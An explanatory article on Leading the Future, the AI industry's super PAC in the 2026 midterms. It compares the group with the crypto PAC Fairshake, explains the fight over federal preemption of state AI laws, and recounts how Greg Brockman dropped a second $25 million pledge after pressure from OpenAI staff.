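# Leading the Future and the attempt to repeat the crypto super PAC's success in the 2026 midterms

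## Super PACs and the founding of Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Investors and executives from the artificial intelligence (AI) industry launched it in August 2025, ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, in which voters chose the whole House and about a third of the Senate. The founders wanted a Congress that would pass one national framework for AI in place of separate state laws. They modeled the group on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, which had spent heavily in the 2024 elections.

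### What a super PAC may and may not do

Federal law caps what one person may give a candidate but not what one person may give a super PAC. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, reached the candidate cap in October 2024 when he gave $3,300 to each of two Republican senators (Massoglia, *Money in Politics Roundup*, 2025). Within a year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to a super PAC.

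In 2010 the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that corporations could spend without limit on independent expenditures, which support or oppose a named candidate without coordination with any campaign. A federal appeals court then ruled that committees that make only independent expenditures could take unlimited money from individuals. Congress has never amended the campaign finance statute to recognize super PACs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, so their rules come largely from the courts and the Federal Election Commission (FEC), to which they report their donations, spending and cash on hand.

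Individuals, corporations, labor unions and other political committees may give to a super PAC, but foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations may not, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The FEC has loosened the rule against coordination between super PACs and candidates. *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025), a report by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter campaign finance law, describes FEC decisions that let candidates coordinate with super PACs on paid canvassing and on text messages asking for donations.

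Most large political operations pair their super PACs with a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which can lobby, run issue campaigns and do some election work. These nonprofits do not have to name their donors, which is why critics speak of "dark money". A super PAC must disclose its donors, but the Congressional Research Service points out that the original source can still stay hidden, because when a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the filing lists only the nonprofit. Public First, the rival AI network that supports stronger safeguards, has a nonprofit at its center. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First only because the company announced it.

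### What reaches the FEC, and when

Super PACs file two types of report, on very different schedules. The periodic report lists the money the committee received, the money it spent, and the cash it had on hand at the closing date. In an election year, a committee that reports quarterly files it by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 31, with extra reports shortly before an election and 30 days after the general election.

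Committees must disclose independent expenditures much faster. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race must report it within 48 hours of the ad's appearance. In the last 20 days before the vote, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. The committee counts spending for a candidate and against the opponent together, but counts the primary and the general election separately.

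Readers can follow a super PAC's ads almost day by day, while its donors stay unknown for weeks or months. Building the Future, for example, joined the Leading the Future network of super PACs late in the campaign. On December 1, 2026, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) listed $2.51 million in spending by the group to support one Republican, Darline Graham, but no receipts, because the latest periodic figures stopped at September 30. Pledges, meaning money that a donor has promised or a PAC has announced, do not appear in filings until someone pays them.

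Filings can also fail to show where the money went. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center filed an FEC complaint about two committees in the network. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, it alleged that each had reported paying virtually all its funds to a single company set up shortly after the committee itself, which hid the real vendors. The FEC has been poorly equipped to test such allegations. Massoglia reported in October 2025 that only two of its six seats were filled and that it had lacked a quorum since May 2025.

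### Primaries and general elections

A super PAC can spend on a primary, in which voters choose one party's nominee, or on the general election in November, in which the nominees face each other. Some states add a runoff between the top two primary candidates if nobody wins a majority. In a safe seat, one that independent raters expect a party to hold easily, that party's primary or runoff effectively determines who wins the seat.

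Texas had several such seats open in 2026. In a solidly Republican district around Lubbock, the businessman Tom Sell took 40% of the vote in the March primary, more than double any rival's share. Leading the Future's Republican arm stayed out of the first round, then spent about $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff, The Texas Tribune reported. The runoff winner would be the heavy favorite in November. In another Texas primary, the same committee paid for nearly half of all the advertising on behalf of Chris Gober, who won the nomination.

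### The launch

Leading the Future announced itself on August 25, 2025, in a press release that Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). According to the release, the group had "more than $100 million" in initial funding "already committed". Its listed supporters included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale (a co-founder of the data company Palantir), and the AI search company Perplexity.

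"Committed" was the important word. Massoglia traces the $100 million to two pledges of $50 million, one from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and the other from the Brockmans, who had no history of political giving anywhere near that scale. The committee's first filing, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows what had arrived by the end of 2025:

| Source | Date | Amount |
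| --- | --- | --- |
| Andreessen Horowitz (split equally between its two founders) | August 22 | $25,000,000 |
| Perplexity | August 22 | $100,000 |
| Greg Brockman | September 12 | $12,500,000 |
| Anna Brockman | September 12 | $12,500,000 |
| Bank interest | October to December | $210,579 |

That is about half of the announced sum, nearly all of it from two sources. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders gave another $25 million early in 2026, but the Brockmans never gave their second $25 million. Neither Conway nor Lonsdale appears in the filing, though Conway gave $500,000 to the network's Democratic arm, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), another page of the same tracker. His support was slightly surprising because he was a Democratic donor who had broken with Fairshake in 2024 over its ads against the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown, according to Moore's *AI Industry Picks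 up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (2025).

Two strategists, one from each party, run the operation. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a digital firm that works for Republican campaigns. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, then governor of New York. He had also been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023. Moore took Vlasto's involvement, the mix of super PACs and nonprofits, and the plan to publish scorecards on candidates as plain evidence that the AI industry was copying crypto.

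The network follows the same two-party plan. American Mission spends on Republicans and Think Big on Democrats, and the lead committee supplies nearly all their money, starting with $5 million each on December 15, 2025. The lead committee also gave $500,000 to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, in October 2025. A state committee, American Mission Florida, received $3 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). With separate arms, the network can address each party's primary voters in terms familiar to them. For example, American Mission's ad for Gober promoted him as a "MAGA warrior" and never mentioned AI.

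### One framework in place of fifty

In its launch release, Leading the Future said it would back "pro-innovation" candidates and oppose policies that hold back AI development or help China overtake the United States. The demand was more specific by November 2025, when Build American AI opened a $10 million campaign to press Congress for a policy that would override state laws. Its director, Nathan Leamer, spoke of "a uniform national approach to AI", as quoted in Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy* (2025), a repost of a CNBC story. In May 2026, Vlasto said the group's candidates would work to "pass a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

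This is called federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, here state AI laws. Supporters argue that a company selling one product across the country cannot reasonably build it to meet fifty different sets of rules, and that the delay would give China an advantage. They can point to the well over a thousand AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026).

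Opponents answer that only the states have acted. Congress is slow and divided, they argue, so overriding state rules before a federal law exists would leave AI companies with very few rules. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) also argued that fear of a patchwork of state laws "bears little resemblance to reality" because the leading state laws are becoming national standards in practice.

The opponents have some good evidence on that narrower point. A count of bills is not very informative, since most bills never pass. Two of the most prominent state laws on advanced AI have also become more alike, because New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had her state's RAISE Act weakened before signing it, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supported the final act, as CNBC reported in *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), and Vlasto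 cited that support when he denied that the group opposes state laws as such. But two similar statutes do not bind the other 48 legislatures, and a company planning years ahead might reasonably want more certainty.

The two camps are closer on the principle of federal preemption than their advertising suggests. Brad Carson, who heads Public First's nonprofit, told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing". The camps disagree about the content of the federal law, above all whether it should be a ceiling, which no state may exceed, or a floor, which leaves stricter state laws standing. A low ceiling would give Leading the Future nearly everything it asked for, while a floor would still leave companies facing different rules in different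 states.

### Where preemption stood in 2025 and 2026

Leading the Future began just after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation that Republicans had put into the 2025 budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, in which he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules could displace a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that act with a less strict one before any court ruled on it.

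None of these actions was a statute. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued at each step that neither a president nor an agency acting alone can cancel state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). If he is right, the industry needs Congress to act, which gives it a reason to spend money on elections.

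The most promising preemption proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would leave in place general law, protections for minors and rules for businesses that use AI. On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan called for "floor preemption" instead. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the new Congress may produce a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

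Campaign money's effect on such a bill is uncertain. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told The Texas Tribune that lawmakers across the board will probably listen to an industry that has spent heavily, and that they may be afraid of angering it. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) goes further, arguing that such spending drowns out the public. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, was more skeptical. He said that the AI PACs mostly back people who already agree with them, and that new members may have little influence because much depends on which party holds the majority and which committees they join.

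### Timeline, August 2025 to November 2026

- **August 25, 2025:** Leading the Future launches with more than $100 million announced.
- **September 12, 2025:** Greg and Anna Brockman pay in $25 million.
- **November 24, 2025:** Build American AI opens its $10 million campaign for a national policy.
- **December 11, 2025:** Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- **December 15, 2025:** American Mission and Think Big receive their first $5 million each.
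- **January 30, 2026:** The lead committee files its first FEC report, with $39.3 million in hand.
- **March 2026:** Texas holds its primaries, and the White House publishes its framework.
- **May 2026:** The Campaign Legal Center files its complaint about hidden payees.
- **June 4, 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan release their draft with three-year preemption.
- **June 2026:** Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act whom Think Big opposed, loses his primary in New York.
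- **June 2026:** Greg Brockman tells staff that the second $25 million will not come.
- **July 2026:** The lead committee has about $31 million left, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).
- **September 30, 2026:** The press reports Brockman's decision.
- **Mid-October 2026:** Building the Future starts to run ads.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterms.
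- **November 19, 2026:** Trahan calls for a federal floor that would leave stricter state laws standing.

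## What the crypto super PAC achieved in 2024 and how to measure success

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that was then about two years old. More than a dozen cryptocurrency firms created Fairshake in 2023, according to NBC Miami. The crypto exchange FTX had collapsed the year before, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was pursuing crypto companies aggressively under President Biden. In the 2024 elections, 53 of the 58 candidates that crypto super PACs spent on won seats in Congress, by the count of The Texas Tribune (2026). Online betting companies also set up a super PAC on the same model and gave it $43 million, according to Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026).

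### How Fairshake worked

Fairshake began by raising a very large sum from a few companies. The crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz each gave $25 million within days of one another in the spring of 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. By June Fairshake had raised about $203 million, according to The Block's *Key Democratic patron Ron Conway departs from top crypto super PAC Fairshake*.

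The network then split its money by party, with Defend American Jobs spending on Republicans and Protect Progress on Democrats. They spent heavily in primaries, typically that of the party likely to win the seat, according to Duong (2026), a researcher at Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for stricter financial rules. This gave the industry allies in whichever party won the majority.

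More than half of the money went into four Senate races. Citation Needed's *Follow the crypto 2024* lists $40.1 million for Bernie Moreno, the Republican who challenged Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and about $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat. Brown and Porter were prominent critics of the crypto industry. The network also spent about $10 million each to support two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. It got the result it wanted in all four races.

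The remaining $60 million or so went to nearly 70 other races, an average of just under $1 million each. Many of these candidates were likely to win anyway. On one primary night in June 2024, Fairshake's preferred candidates won half a dozen races, none of them competitive, according to NBC Miami. Defend American Jobs spent more than $3 million on West Virginia Governor Jim Justice, who won his Senate race with about 68% of the vote, according to Blockworks' *The newest pro-crypto faces on Capitol Hill*.

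Fairshake largely stayed out of the Massachusetts race between Elizabeth Warren, a leading Democratic critic of crypto, and John Deaton, a Republican who ran on an openly pro-crypto platform. Deaton lost by nearly 20 points. White (2026), in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*, suggests that the network had judged the race unwinnable and needed to back winners to look powerful.

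The ads seldom mentioned crypto. An observer quoted in Newsio (2024) called this "probably a savvy move", since the subject might put some voters off. Coinbase had talked of 50 million crypto owners as a possible voting bloc, but a column in Fortune (2024) took the industry's ads in the battleground races as a sign that it did not believe in the "crypto voter" either.

Finally, Fairshake kept money in reserve as a threat for the next cycle. Soon after the election it had about $30 million left and its main donors had promised another $73 million, according to CoinDesk's profile *Fairshake*. White puts the leftover money at $64 million, perhaps because some of the pledges had come in by the date she used. At the start of 2026 the network had $193 million in cash.

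In May 2026 Fairshake still had $165 million and had not said which races it would enter. This infuriated Republicans who had promoted crypto bills and expected help, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). The silence may have helped Fairshake, though, because members of either party could still imagine being its next target.

### The 2024 record and its different totals

Three days after the vote, crypto-backed candidates had won all 48 decided races and led in five of the eight still open, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto’s $135 Million Campaign Is Undefeated in 48 Races So Far* (2024). If those leads held, they would have won 53 of 56 races, slightly better than The Texas Tribune's count of 53 out of 58, or 91%. The two extra losses may be candidates who lost in primaries. Dan Helmer, a Virginia Democrat, lost his House primary despite almost $4 million in crypto support.

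The published money totals range more widely, mainly because they count different things:

| Total | What it counts | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $131 million | Spending by the Fairshake network on 71 races | Duong |
| More than $133 million | Spending by all crypto PACs, up to early November 2024 | Citation Needed |
| About $135 million | The industry's spending on more than 50 candidates, days after the vote | Bloomberg Law |
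| About $139 million | Spending by Fairshake and its two affiliates, in a later count | *Fairshake* |
| More than $170 million | Contributions from crypto companies to super PACs and similar committees | Public Citizen |
| About $203 million | Money Fairshake had raised by June 2024 | The Block |

The four spending totals are within about 6% of one another, and different cut-off dates could explain most of the gap. The fundraising totals are harder to reconcile. Citation Needed reports that all crypto PACs together raised more than $175 million, which is less than The Block reports for Fairshake alone. One of the two may have included pledges or counted transfers between committees twice. The most useful figure for comparing Fairshake with Leading the Future is $131 million, because it covers only one network's spending.

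### The campaign against Sherrod Brown

Brown chaired the Senate Banking Committee, through which most crypto legislation has to pass. He held hearings on crypto's harm to consumers and its use in crime, and he wanted stricter regulation. In August 2024 the network announced that it would spend $12 million to help Moreno beat him.

Fairshake lost a donor over the announcement. Ron Conway, who had given it $500,000, was due to meet Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, the next day to discuss Democrats' views on crypto. Conway called the decision "shortsighted and stupid" in an email to the other donors and said he was finished with the group (Gerut, 2024, *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies*). Fairshake went ahead anyway. By late September, its Republican arm had spent $40.1 million on the race, virtually all of it on making and airing ads (Sludge, 2024).

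Brown lost by just over 3.5 percentage points. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said the race had shown that "it's politically unpopular to be anti-crypto", as quoted in Salem News (2025).

The Ohio result is weak evidence of voters' views on crypto, because the ads rarely mentioned it. At most, the result shows that $40 million of advertising on other subjects can help unseat a senator, and even that is uncertain. Brown would have won if fewer than one voter in fifty had switched sides, and an advertising campaign of that size may well have moved that many people. But Trump carried Ohio comfortably on the same day, and Brown might have lost without any crypto money.

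Brown's defeat also changed less in the Senate than its fame suggests. Republicans won 53 seats, and they would still have taken over the Banking Committee with 52 if he had won. The committee's new chairman, Tim Scott, nonetheless thanked the audience at a crypto conference in August 2025 "for getting rid of Sherrod Brown", as quoted in Axios' *Sherrod Brown challenges crypto PACs to rematch in Senate bid* (2025).

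### What Congress did next

In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act with the crypto industry's backing and votes from both parties. The act regulates stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar.

The industry's bigger goal was the CLARITY Act, which would set rules for the wider crypto market. It would split oversight between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a far smaller agency that would get most of the authority. Supporters say that tens of millions of Americans own crypto without clear regulatory protection, and that the rules now change with each president. Critics say the industry was trying to choose a weak regulator, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

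The House passed a version of the Clarity Act in 2025. In May 2026 the Senate Banking Committee approved the bill with the votes of all 13 Republicans and two of the 11 Democrats. On September 15 the full Senate voted 49 to 50 on whether to advance it, short of the 60 votes it needed. All the Democrats and four Republicans voted no, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). One of the four, Thom Tillis, switched his vote for procedural reasons, so the bill had about 50 supporters, ten fewer than it needed. Its backers must decide whether to try again, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

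The case for crediting Fairshake with the GENIUS Act rests mostly on timing. The industry spent a record sum, its candidates won, and the act became law eight months later. White gives a more direct example from two 2025 special elections in Florida, where crypto super PACs spent $1.67 million on Randy Fine and more than $500,000 on Jimmy Patronis. Both men then voted for the GENIUS and CLARITY Acts. But both districts were heavily Republican, and almost any Republican who won there would probably have voted the same way.

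Trump's victory is a strong rival explanation for the change in crypto policy. Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, and the new president favored crypto and appointed a former adviser to the industry to run the SEC. The SEC's change in policy did not require a House vote.

Fairshake had more money in reserve in 2026 than it had spent in all of 2024, yet the same Congress that had passed one crypto bill blocked another, the CLARITY Act. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, blames public anger over the Trump family's own crypto businesses and over corporate influence in politics. She writes for The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, and is hostile to the industry, but the vote supports her narrower point that the money could not keep the support of even crypto's Democratic allies. The spending probably made some Democrats more willing to support a bill they could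 already accept, but there is little sign that it could win their votes for one they disliked.

### Four measures of success

The easiest measure to quote is the win rate, the share of races in which the side a PAC spent on won. It is also the easiest to inflate. Imagine a super PAC that enters 20 races:

| Type of race | Races | Spent on each | Won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 16 | $100,000 | 16 |
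| Competitive | 4 | $5 million | 1 |

Its win rate is 85% (17 of 20), but it won only one of the four races that were in doubt. Of the $21.6 million it spent, $6.6 million, or 31%, went to winners. A PAC can raise its win rate by adding safe races and protect it by avoiding contests like Warren's.

Fairshake's record is stronger than this invented one because the PAC also won its four most expensive races. Not all four were close, so Ohio and Michigan are better tests of its influence than Arizona and California. CoinDesk's *Fairshake Notches Another Win With Arizona's Ruben Gallego* (2024) noted that polls and prediction markets had consistently favored Gallego. In California, Porter would have faced a difficult race against Adam Schiff, a fellow Democrat, even if she had survived the primary.

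Counting only wins in competitive races excludes most of the easy wins that inflate a PAC's record. The analyst has to rate the contest in which the PAC spent, because a seat that is safe in November can have a competitive primary. Protect Progress, for example, spent almost $1 million on Julie Johnson before her Democratic primary in Texas, which mattered much more than the general election.

This measure leaves very few races to judge by. If each competitive race is a coin flip, a PAC whose ads have no effect still has a 5 in 16 chance of winning at least three out of four. Other groups may also deserve credit for the wins. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reports that 61 of the 65 races Fairshake's network entered in 2024 also drew money from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, its super PAC or its employees. That count probably overstates the overlap, since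 a small donation from one employee is enough to include a race. Still, Fairshake's effect is hard to isolate in some races. It spent $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat, but he lost his primary partly because of his criticism of Israel.

Deterrence is the effect on politicians whom the PAC never spends against. If it works, it matters far more than winning a few seats, because one expensive defeat can influence hundreds of other members. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which opposes the crypto PACs, told The Texas Tribune that their spending had a "chilling effect" on politicians who might have supported stricter rules, and that crypto had been "the only player on the block". Leading the Future, by contrast, had a rival from early on, and politicians have less reason to fear a PAC when another fund has promised to defend them.

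Brown is the best example of a politician who changed his tone. When he ran for the Senate again in 2026, he gave muted answers about crypto, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism*. Signal Cleveland (2026) quotes his campaign manager promising that he would "keep an open mind". But a candidate can easily soften his tone without committing himself to a vote. Politicians may also change their position to win support, even without a threat. Mike Rogers, Slotkin's Republican opponent in Michigan, had dismissed Bitcoin in 2017 as a tool for criminals but supported crypto by 2024, though Fairshake still spent $10 million on Slotkin.

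Votes are better evidence of deterrence than statements, and the CLARITY Act was a good test. According to Davis-Diver, the industry had regularly threatened a repeat of the 2024 Brown race in Ohio. Any fear that race had created was not enough to decide this vote. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat seeking reelection in Georgia, and Susan Collins, a Republican in a tight race in Maine, both voted no, less than two months before the election. By then Fairshake had already lost one expensive fight in 2026, the Democratic Senate primary in Illinois.

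The last measure, laws passed, is closest to what the donors want but the hardest to trace back to an advertisement. The GENIUS Act might have passed without Fairshake, and the CLARITY Act might have done even worse without it. A count of laws also leaves out the bills an industry stops and the content of the laws that pass. A federal AI law that set only minimum standards, which states could exceed, would add to the count but fall well short of Leading the Future's goal.

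### The donors and advisers in common

Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, is the clearest link between the two networks because he is also Fairshake's spokesman and knows the crypto campaign from the inside. He also speaks for the Cedar Innovation Foundation, a crypto nonprofit, according to White.

Conway also gave $500,000 to each network. Coinbase and Ripple, Fairshake's two largest donors in the 2026 cycle, do not appear among Leading the Future's main backers. Ripple's co-founder Chris Larsen paid for a separate PAC that supported Alex Bores, the New York candidate whom Leading the Future tried hardest to defeat. People from OpenAI took the crypto companies' place. Greg Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, both helped start Leading the Future, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Public Citizen cites.

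Andreessen Horowitz is the only very large donor to both networks, and its priorities have shifted. It gave about $47 million to crypto PACs in the 2024 cycle. By spring 2026, it had given about $24 million to Fairshake for the new cycle and $50 million to Leading the Future.

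## How Greg Brockman's second $25 million was lost

Greg and Anna Brockman decided not to pay the second $25 million they had pledged to Leading the Future. The amount was a quarter of the sum the group advertised at its launch. Neither side announced the decision, which became public on September 30, 2026, when The New York Times reported on a message Greg Brockman had written to OpenAI staff in June.

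### The pledge and the missed payment

Before 2025, Brockman's largest political gift was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to WIRED's February 2026 interview, *OpenAI’s President Gave Millions to Trump. He Says It’s for Humanity*. In September 2025, he and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, in addition to their gift to Leading the Future. The MAGA Inc. gift was nearly a quarter of the $102 million the committee raised in the second half of the year, according to figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

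Brockman told WIRED that he was giving partly because the public had turned against AI and he wanted to support politicians who defended it anyway. A person with direct knowledge told WIRED that he and his wife had pledged Leading the Future another $25 million for 2026. In February, the group told the Times that the money would arrive in the first quarter, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the Times and The Wall Street Journal.

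The payment did not arrive in the first quarter or the second. FEC filings showed that the money was missing, but not whether it was late or canceled. Brockman told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the ways the group had used its money. On June 1, OpenAI published a statement distancing itself from the group. Ten days later, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time".

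The last three words left him room to change his mind, but he did not do so. Representatives of the Brockmans and of Leading the Future declined to comment when the Times published the message.

### What OpenAI employees objected to

Some OpenAI employees were already uneasy in February. WIRED reported that many of them accepted that the company had to work with the government but felt that Brockman was doing more than the business required. One researcher said so anonymously. Brockman replied that no decision at OpenAI had ever pleased everyone, "even when we were 10 people".

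By May the complaints had reached management. At a tense meeting, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to explain how the company was connected to the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. They were also unhappy with OpenAI's own lobbying, especially its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Some saw the Brockmans' gift as another attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

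*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which Semafor published two days after the Times story, gives the fullest account of the argument, based on internal Slack messages that Lovely obtained. Engineers and researchers warned that the super PAC was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented staff to competitors such as Anthropic, which takes a stricter line on safety, according to a summary of the messages in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (*خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط*, 2026). The warning about staff was probably more effective, because a manager can disagree with employees about regulation and still worry about losing them.

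OpenAI's leaders first responded with a public statement, which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed for employees on June 1. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had never given to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity. The central sentence, in bold, was "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company’s views." OpenAI also criticized "astroturfing", or passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

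Some of the critics welcomed the statement. Jason Wolfe, who works on AI alignment, said he was happy with it and disliked much of what he had heard about the super PAC. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, pointed out that employees could now show it to congressional staff. The statement did not address the unpaid $25 million, but Brockman did in his Slack message, writing that he felt "terrible" that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction for people there.

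### How separate OpenAI was from the super PAC

The documents support OpenAI on the narrow question of who paid. FEC records list the Brockmans' gifts and none from the company. OpenAI had also explained its policy months before the row in May. In a February memo to staff, Lehane wrote that the company would not make donations like the one Anthropic had just announced for Public First. He told Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs*, that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its political spending.

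The June statement made the separation look more complete than it was by leaving out Lehane's part in founding the super PAC. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed he had picked Josh Vlasto to help run it. Neither OpenAI nor the super PAC denied this when asked, though that is only weak evidence that it is true.

Transformer's better evidence was two text messages from Nathan Leamer, the director of Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. On May 3 he wrote that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt directly with Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt. A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that no part of the network had ever received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made all the decisions. OpenAI said that Lehane had no current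 involvement, and that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. If so, his messages are not evidence that OpenAI paid anything, though a senior figure in the network was treating the company and its president as the same. OpenAI's denial about Build American AI is also narrower than it sounds, because the nonprofit received money from the lead super PAC, which had raised about half of its funds by then from the Brockmans.

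The nonprofit, Build American AI, caused much of the trouble that spring. On May 28 it announced support for an Illinois AI safety bill but criticized the bill's requirement for outside audits of advanced models. The same day, Brockman publicly rejected claims that OpenAI was funding the super PAC, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Then, days after OpenAI condemned astroturfing, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous fake accounts on X.

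### QuitGPT and the pledge to refuse the money

OpenAI was under pressure from customers too. QuitGPT, a campaign that began in early February 2026, urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organizers cited the Brockmans' donations and the use of a ChatGPT-based tool to screen résumés at Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations. They claimed 700,000 pledges by mid-February and more than 2.5 million participants after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department on February 27.

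*Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (Everything PR News, 2026) points out that those numbers come from the organizers. The larger one combines people who canceled with people who only promised to or shared a post. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users at the time, so even if all 2.5 million had been weekly users and had left, it would have lost under 0.3% of them. The share of revenue lost could have been larger, because most users do not pay, but OpenAI has not published cancellation figures.

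The same organizers later campaigned against the super PAC itself. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, the website of a coalition of more than 50 groups, asks politicians to pledge to reject Leading the Future's money. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Greg Casar of Texas and Pat Ryan of New York have signed. The organizers say their priority is "making LTF toxic".

The pledge is mostly symbolic, because candidates never receive a super PAC's money and cannot stop its ads. A signer can only disown the help. That could still hurt the group, since an ad is worth less if the candidate it praises has to apologize for it.

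Some of the coalition's accusations go further than the evidence. On its website, the coalition says that "ChatGPT & Palantir built" the super PAC. Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale backed the launch, but the committee's filing for 2025 lists neither company as a donor. The coalition's organizers also say that the super PAC's main goal is to destroy AI regulation by any means, which the super PAC disputes. The accusation about fake accounts is better supported because of Build American AI's admission.

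### Why Brockman stopped

Lovely credits the employees in the headline, and the timing fits. Employees confronted Lehane in May, OpenAI published its statement on June 1, and Brockman wrote his message ten days later. The message is the best evidence of his motives because he wrote it for colleagues, not the press. The harms he named were damage to the company's reputation and distraction for its staff.

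But the payment was already late when the tense meeting took place in May. Leading the Future had expected it by March 31. Employees had complained in February, so their unease may have delayed the money from the start. Brockman may also have had his own doubts, or have been slow for some ordinary reason. No published document explains the first missed deadline.

Brockman seems to have decided that the gift was no longer worth the trouble it was causing at work, so "forced" is probably also too strong. The money was the Brockmans' own, and OpenAI's stated policy let employees donate as they liked. Nothing published so far shows that anyone threatened Brockman's position or ordered him to stop.

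His doubts about the group's spending are harder to weigh, because he voiced them in May only in general terms and did not connect them to the unpaid money. In the June message, which *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes at greater length, he wrote that he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it". This suggests that he hoped to change the group.

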